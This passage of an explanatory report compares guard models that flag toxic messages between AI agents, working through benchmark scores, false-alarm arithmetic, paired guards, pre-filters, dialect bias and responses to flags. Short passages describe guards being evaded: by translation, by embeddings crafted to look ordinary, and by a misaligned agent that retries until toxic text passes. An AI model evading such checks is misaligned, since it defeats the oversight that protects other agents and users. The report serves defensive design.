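| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 83.1 (separate version) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 83.6 | 78.1 |
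| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.4 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | 4 billion | 80.2 | not given |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 65.6 | 50.4 |

This comparison isn't independent, since Lenin and colleagues work for the company that makes HaloGuard and took the other guards' scores from earlier papers, several by competing developers. HaloGuard 2.0 leads Qwen3Guard by only 0.06 points in English, and its developers chose its thresholds on the same six test sets. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other half, the average was 83.3, slightly below Qwen3Guard. They had also used the guard's mistakes on these sets to design its new training data,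 although they excluded the test texts themselves. The safest conclusion is that a very small guard can roughly match the best larger ones.

The averages combine very different results. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of the harmful replies in the WildGuardTest test set. In another test set, Aegis 2.0, it missed only 7.9% but wrongly flagged 27.0% of the harmless ones. Some of these errors may be due to the tests. The developers examined 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, but they judged these cases by their own policy.

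Scores for gpt-oss-safeguard depend on the policy a tester supplies. *TWGuard* tested it with Llama Guard's policy, while *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested it with the annotation standards for its own training data. A low score may therefore mean that the policy didn't fit the test.

Most guards in the table score lower in 17 languages than in English, though the two columns use different texts, so language isn't the only difference. *Opir* (2026) cites evidence that translated harmful text can get past guards built mainly for English, and that some insults are specific to a culture and have no English equivalent. *OpenGuardrails* reports that its guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but such counts are a poor guide to accuracy because a guard can process a language without recognising its insults.

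### Tests on hatred

The test sets in the table cover many kinds of harm, including weapons and crime, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a guard detects abuse. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) independently tested how well nine classifiers, including Detoxify and Perspective, detect hatred specifically. They used about 7,800 texts that six language models had written about groups such as Muslims or women. They didn't test any of the guards in the table.

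On text written by models, the best classifier, TweetHate, reached an F1 of 0.84, and the original version of Detoxify reached 0.80. On comments written by people, they scored only 0.66 and 0.58. Detoxify also scored 0.91 on texts by GPT-3.5 but 0.61 on texts by GPT-4. Part of this drop occurred because 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with only 30% of the GPT-4 texts, and F1 tends to fall when hateful texts are rarer. Still, a developer who replaces the model that generates text in a pipeline should test the guard model again on the new model's output.

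Implied hatred is harder to detect than open hatred. *SoftHateBench* (2026) used a model to rewrite openly hateful positions as reasonable-sounding arguments for blaming or excluding a group. The resulting 4,745 texts target 28 groups. Small classifiers, general language models and safety models all did worse on these texts than on open hatred. Summarisers can accidentally soften hatred in a similar way. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) describes a review of 56 studies of hate detection, only 30.4% of which fully addressed implied hatred.

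### One million messages

Even an accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms when toxic messages are rare. Suppose agents exchange one million messages, of which 0.5% are toxic, and a guard detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Not toxic | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

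Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flags, or about 31%, are correct. If 3% of the messages were toxic, as on early Moltbook, about 74% of the same guard's flags would be correct.

The 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic for some kinds of text. On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard 2.0 detected 69.9% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones. At these rates, it would correctly flag 3,495 of the million messages and wrongly flag 48,755, so about 7% of its flags would be right. Becker and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply false-alarm rates of about 11% for TweetHate and 31% for Detoxify. Their texts were all about social groups, and WildGuardTest includes deliberate attacks, so the rates should be lower for ordinary messages between agents, but a developer has to measure them on the system's own traffic.

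Measuring the misses takes much more work. The 500 toxic messages that the guard lets through are spread among 985,550 unflagged messages, so a person reading a random sample would find about one in every 2,000. Checking messages that score just below the threshold would find some of them faster, but not the insults that the guard scores far below it.

### A second guard

A developer who adds a second guard can have the system act only when both guards flag a message, or when either one does. Suppose the second guard is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent. Requiring both flags catches 4,050 toxic messages and raises about 100 false alarms, so almost 98% of the flagged messages are toxic. However, it misses 950 toxic messages, compared with 500 for a single guard. Acting on either flag misses only 50 toxic messages but raises about 19,800 false alarms, so only 20% of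 the flagged messages are toxic.

These gains depend on the guards making different mistakes. If they mostly make the same ones, the second guard adds little. Suppose that 400 of the 500 missed messages contain polite contempt that neither guard recognises. The second guard can then catch at most the other 100. Now suppose that 80% of the first guard's false alarms are quoted insults, and that the second guard flags these as well. Requiring both guards to flag a message still leaves about 7,960 false alarms, and only 34% of the flags are correct.

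Guards with different names may share the same blind spots because many of them are related. *SalamahBench* reports that Meta trained Llama Guard 4 partly on data derived from Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard and the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 were both trained on PolyGuardMix. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges whole replies helped label the training data for the version that judges single tokens.

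To check whether two guards miss the same messages, a developer can run both on a few thousand labelled messages and count the toxic ones that neither catches. If each guard misses 10% of toxic messages and their errors are independent, about 1% should get past both. A figure near 10% means the second guard catches almost nothing that the first misses.

### A cheap filter before the guard

Running a guard on every message takes time and money. On one H100 processor, HaloGuard 2.0 handled 2,705 reply tokens per second when it checked 64 replies at once. A million 200-token messages would take that processor about 20 hours, not counting the time to read the prompts.

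A filter that uses less compute than the guard model can select which messages the guard checks. One kind compares each message's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with those of known toxic messages. Another is a small classifier such as those in *Opir*, some of which use networks with only 32 million parameters.

Suppose that such a filter sends the guard 10% of the million messages, including 95% of the toxic ones. The guard then receives 4,750 toxic messages and catches 4,275 of them, 225 fewer than if it had read everything. The loss could be smaller if the toxic messages that the filter drops are ones the guard would have missed anyway.

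An attacker can get around an embedding filter more easily than these figures suggest. The filter relies on a clear gap between the embeddings of malicious and ordinary messages, and an attacker can write malicious messages whose embeddings are close to those of ordinary ones (*When Embedding-based Defenses Fail*, 2026).

### False alarms about groups, dialects and quotations

False alarms affect some subjects and writers more than others. Becker and colleagues found that most of their classifiers wrongly flagged many texts about gay people. Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, but only 87 of them (15%) were. One wrongly flagged text says that gay people are awesome and that the writer is glad to be gay.

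Becker and colleagues attribute the problem to their thresholds, which they had set to give the highest overall F1, because it didn't appear when they repeated the check with the original study's results. A threshold that looks best on average can therefore be much too low for one group. Only one of the nine classifiers avoided the problem, which again shows why adding a second classifier may not help.

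Older classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English, but there is less evidence on how the newest guards handle dialects. *TWGuard* notes that NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard were trained on large Mandarin datasets that don't distinguish between regions, so they may misclassify usage particular to Taiwan. Researchers often don't check for such differences. According to Vergani, only 35.7% of the studies in the review fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness.

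A guard model's overall false-alarm rate can hide a serious problem for one group of writers. If 2% of harmless messages are in a certain dialect, and the guard flags 10% of these but only 0.8% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is still about 1%. In a pipeline that collects forum posts, this guard would remove the views of one community far more often than those of others.

Quoted abuse also causes false alarms, as when Detoxify flagged the polite agents for repeating insults. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard also flagged harmless uses of "shoot" and "kill", as in shooting a photo or killing the lights. They first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe, which halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points because the guard began to treat entire subjects as safe. A developer who wants a guard to accept quotations should therefore also train it on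 texts that use the same words to insult someone.

### What to do with a flagged message

A guard only returns a verdict, and the surrounding software decides what happens next. For example, the agent framework spade_llm lets a check pass a message, modify it, block it, or log a warning and let it through. When one agent messages another, the main options are to redact the message, have the sender write a new one, isolate the sender, or ask a person.

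Redaction has the best evidence. In Wang and colleagues' simulated discussions, it nearly eliminated the spread of toxicity between agents, as did polite rewriting. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tested a related step for unsafe actions rather than toxicity. It kept everything before a message the same, then delivered the message, masked it, or replaced it with neutral text of the same length. The same design could show whether a visible gap in a conversation itself affects the next agent.

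Regeneration suits a safe agent that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an agent writes a toxic message once in a thousand attempts and must try again whenever the guard from the example flags its text. About one in 10,000 of the messages that finally pass will be toxic. But if a misaligned agent writes toxic text 90% of the time, nearly half of the messages that pass will be toxic, because each new attempt is another chance to get past the guard. Chern and colleagues' hostile agent likewise became only slightly less toxic when it revised its own answers. Hashemi and Macy tested a step before the check for agents in social networks, in which they asked the model to consider a post's harmful effects. Models were then less willing to post harmful content, but the study didn't test repeated attempts after a flag.

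Isolating an agent cuts it off from all the others, so a single flag is a poor reason to do it when two flags in three are wrong. Over 1,000 messages, a safe agent would collect about 10 flags and an agent that is toxic in a fifth of its messages about 188, so the flag rate separates them well. However, the flag rate would also single out a harmless agent whose job is to report on abuse. Researchers have developed ways to detect and remove suspicious agents, but the attacks in *When Embedding-based Defenses Fail* spread misinformation, not insults.

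*HARP* (2026), a study of how harm grows in multi-agent systems, includes an instruction for a model to read an agent's log and rate the harm of its current action. A similar check for toxicity could use the log to detect an agent becoming gradually ruder, even if each message stays below the threshold. None of the studies considered here tested this suggestion.

Human review is also mostly a recommendation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes approval checkpoints in the software around an agent and warns that the need for oversight can outgrow people's capacity to intervene. In the example with a million messages, a person who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need about 120 hours. The newspaper could reduce this time by redacting flagged messages automatically and asking an editor only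 about those that change the article.

Reid and colleagues also point out that the available controls depend on who runs the agents. The newspaper can isolate any of its four agents. Organisations that share a platform need to agree on rules first. On the open internet, a developer can't remove somebody else's hostile agent and can only check what their own agents read and write.
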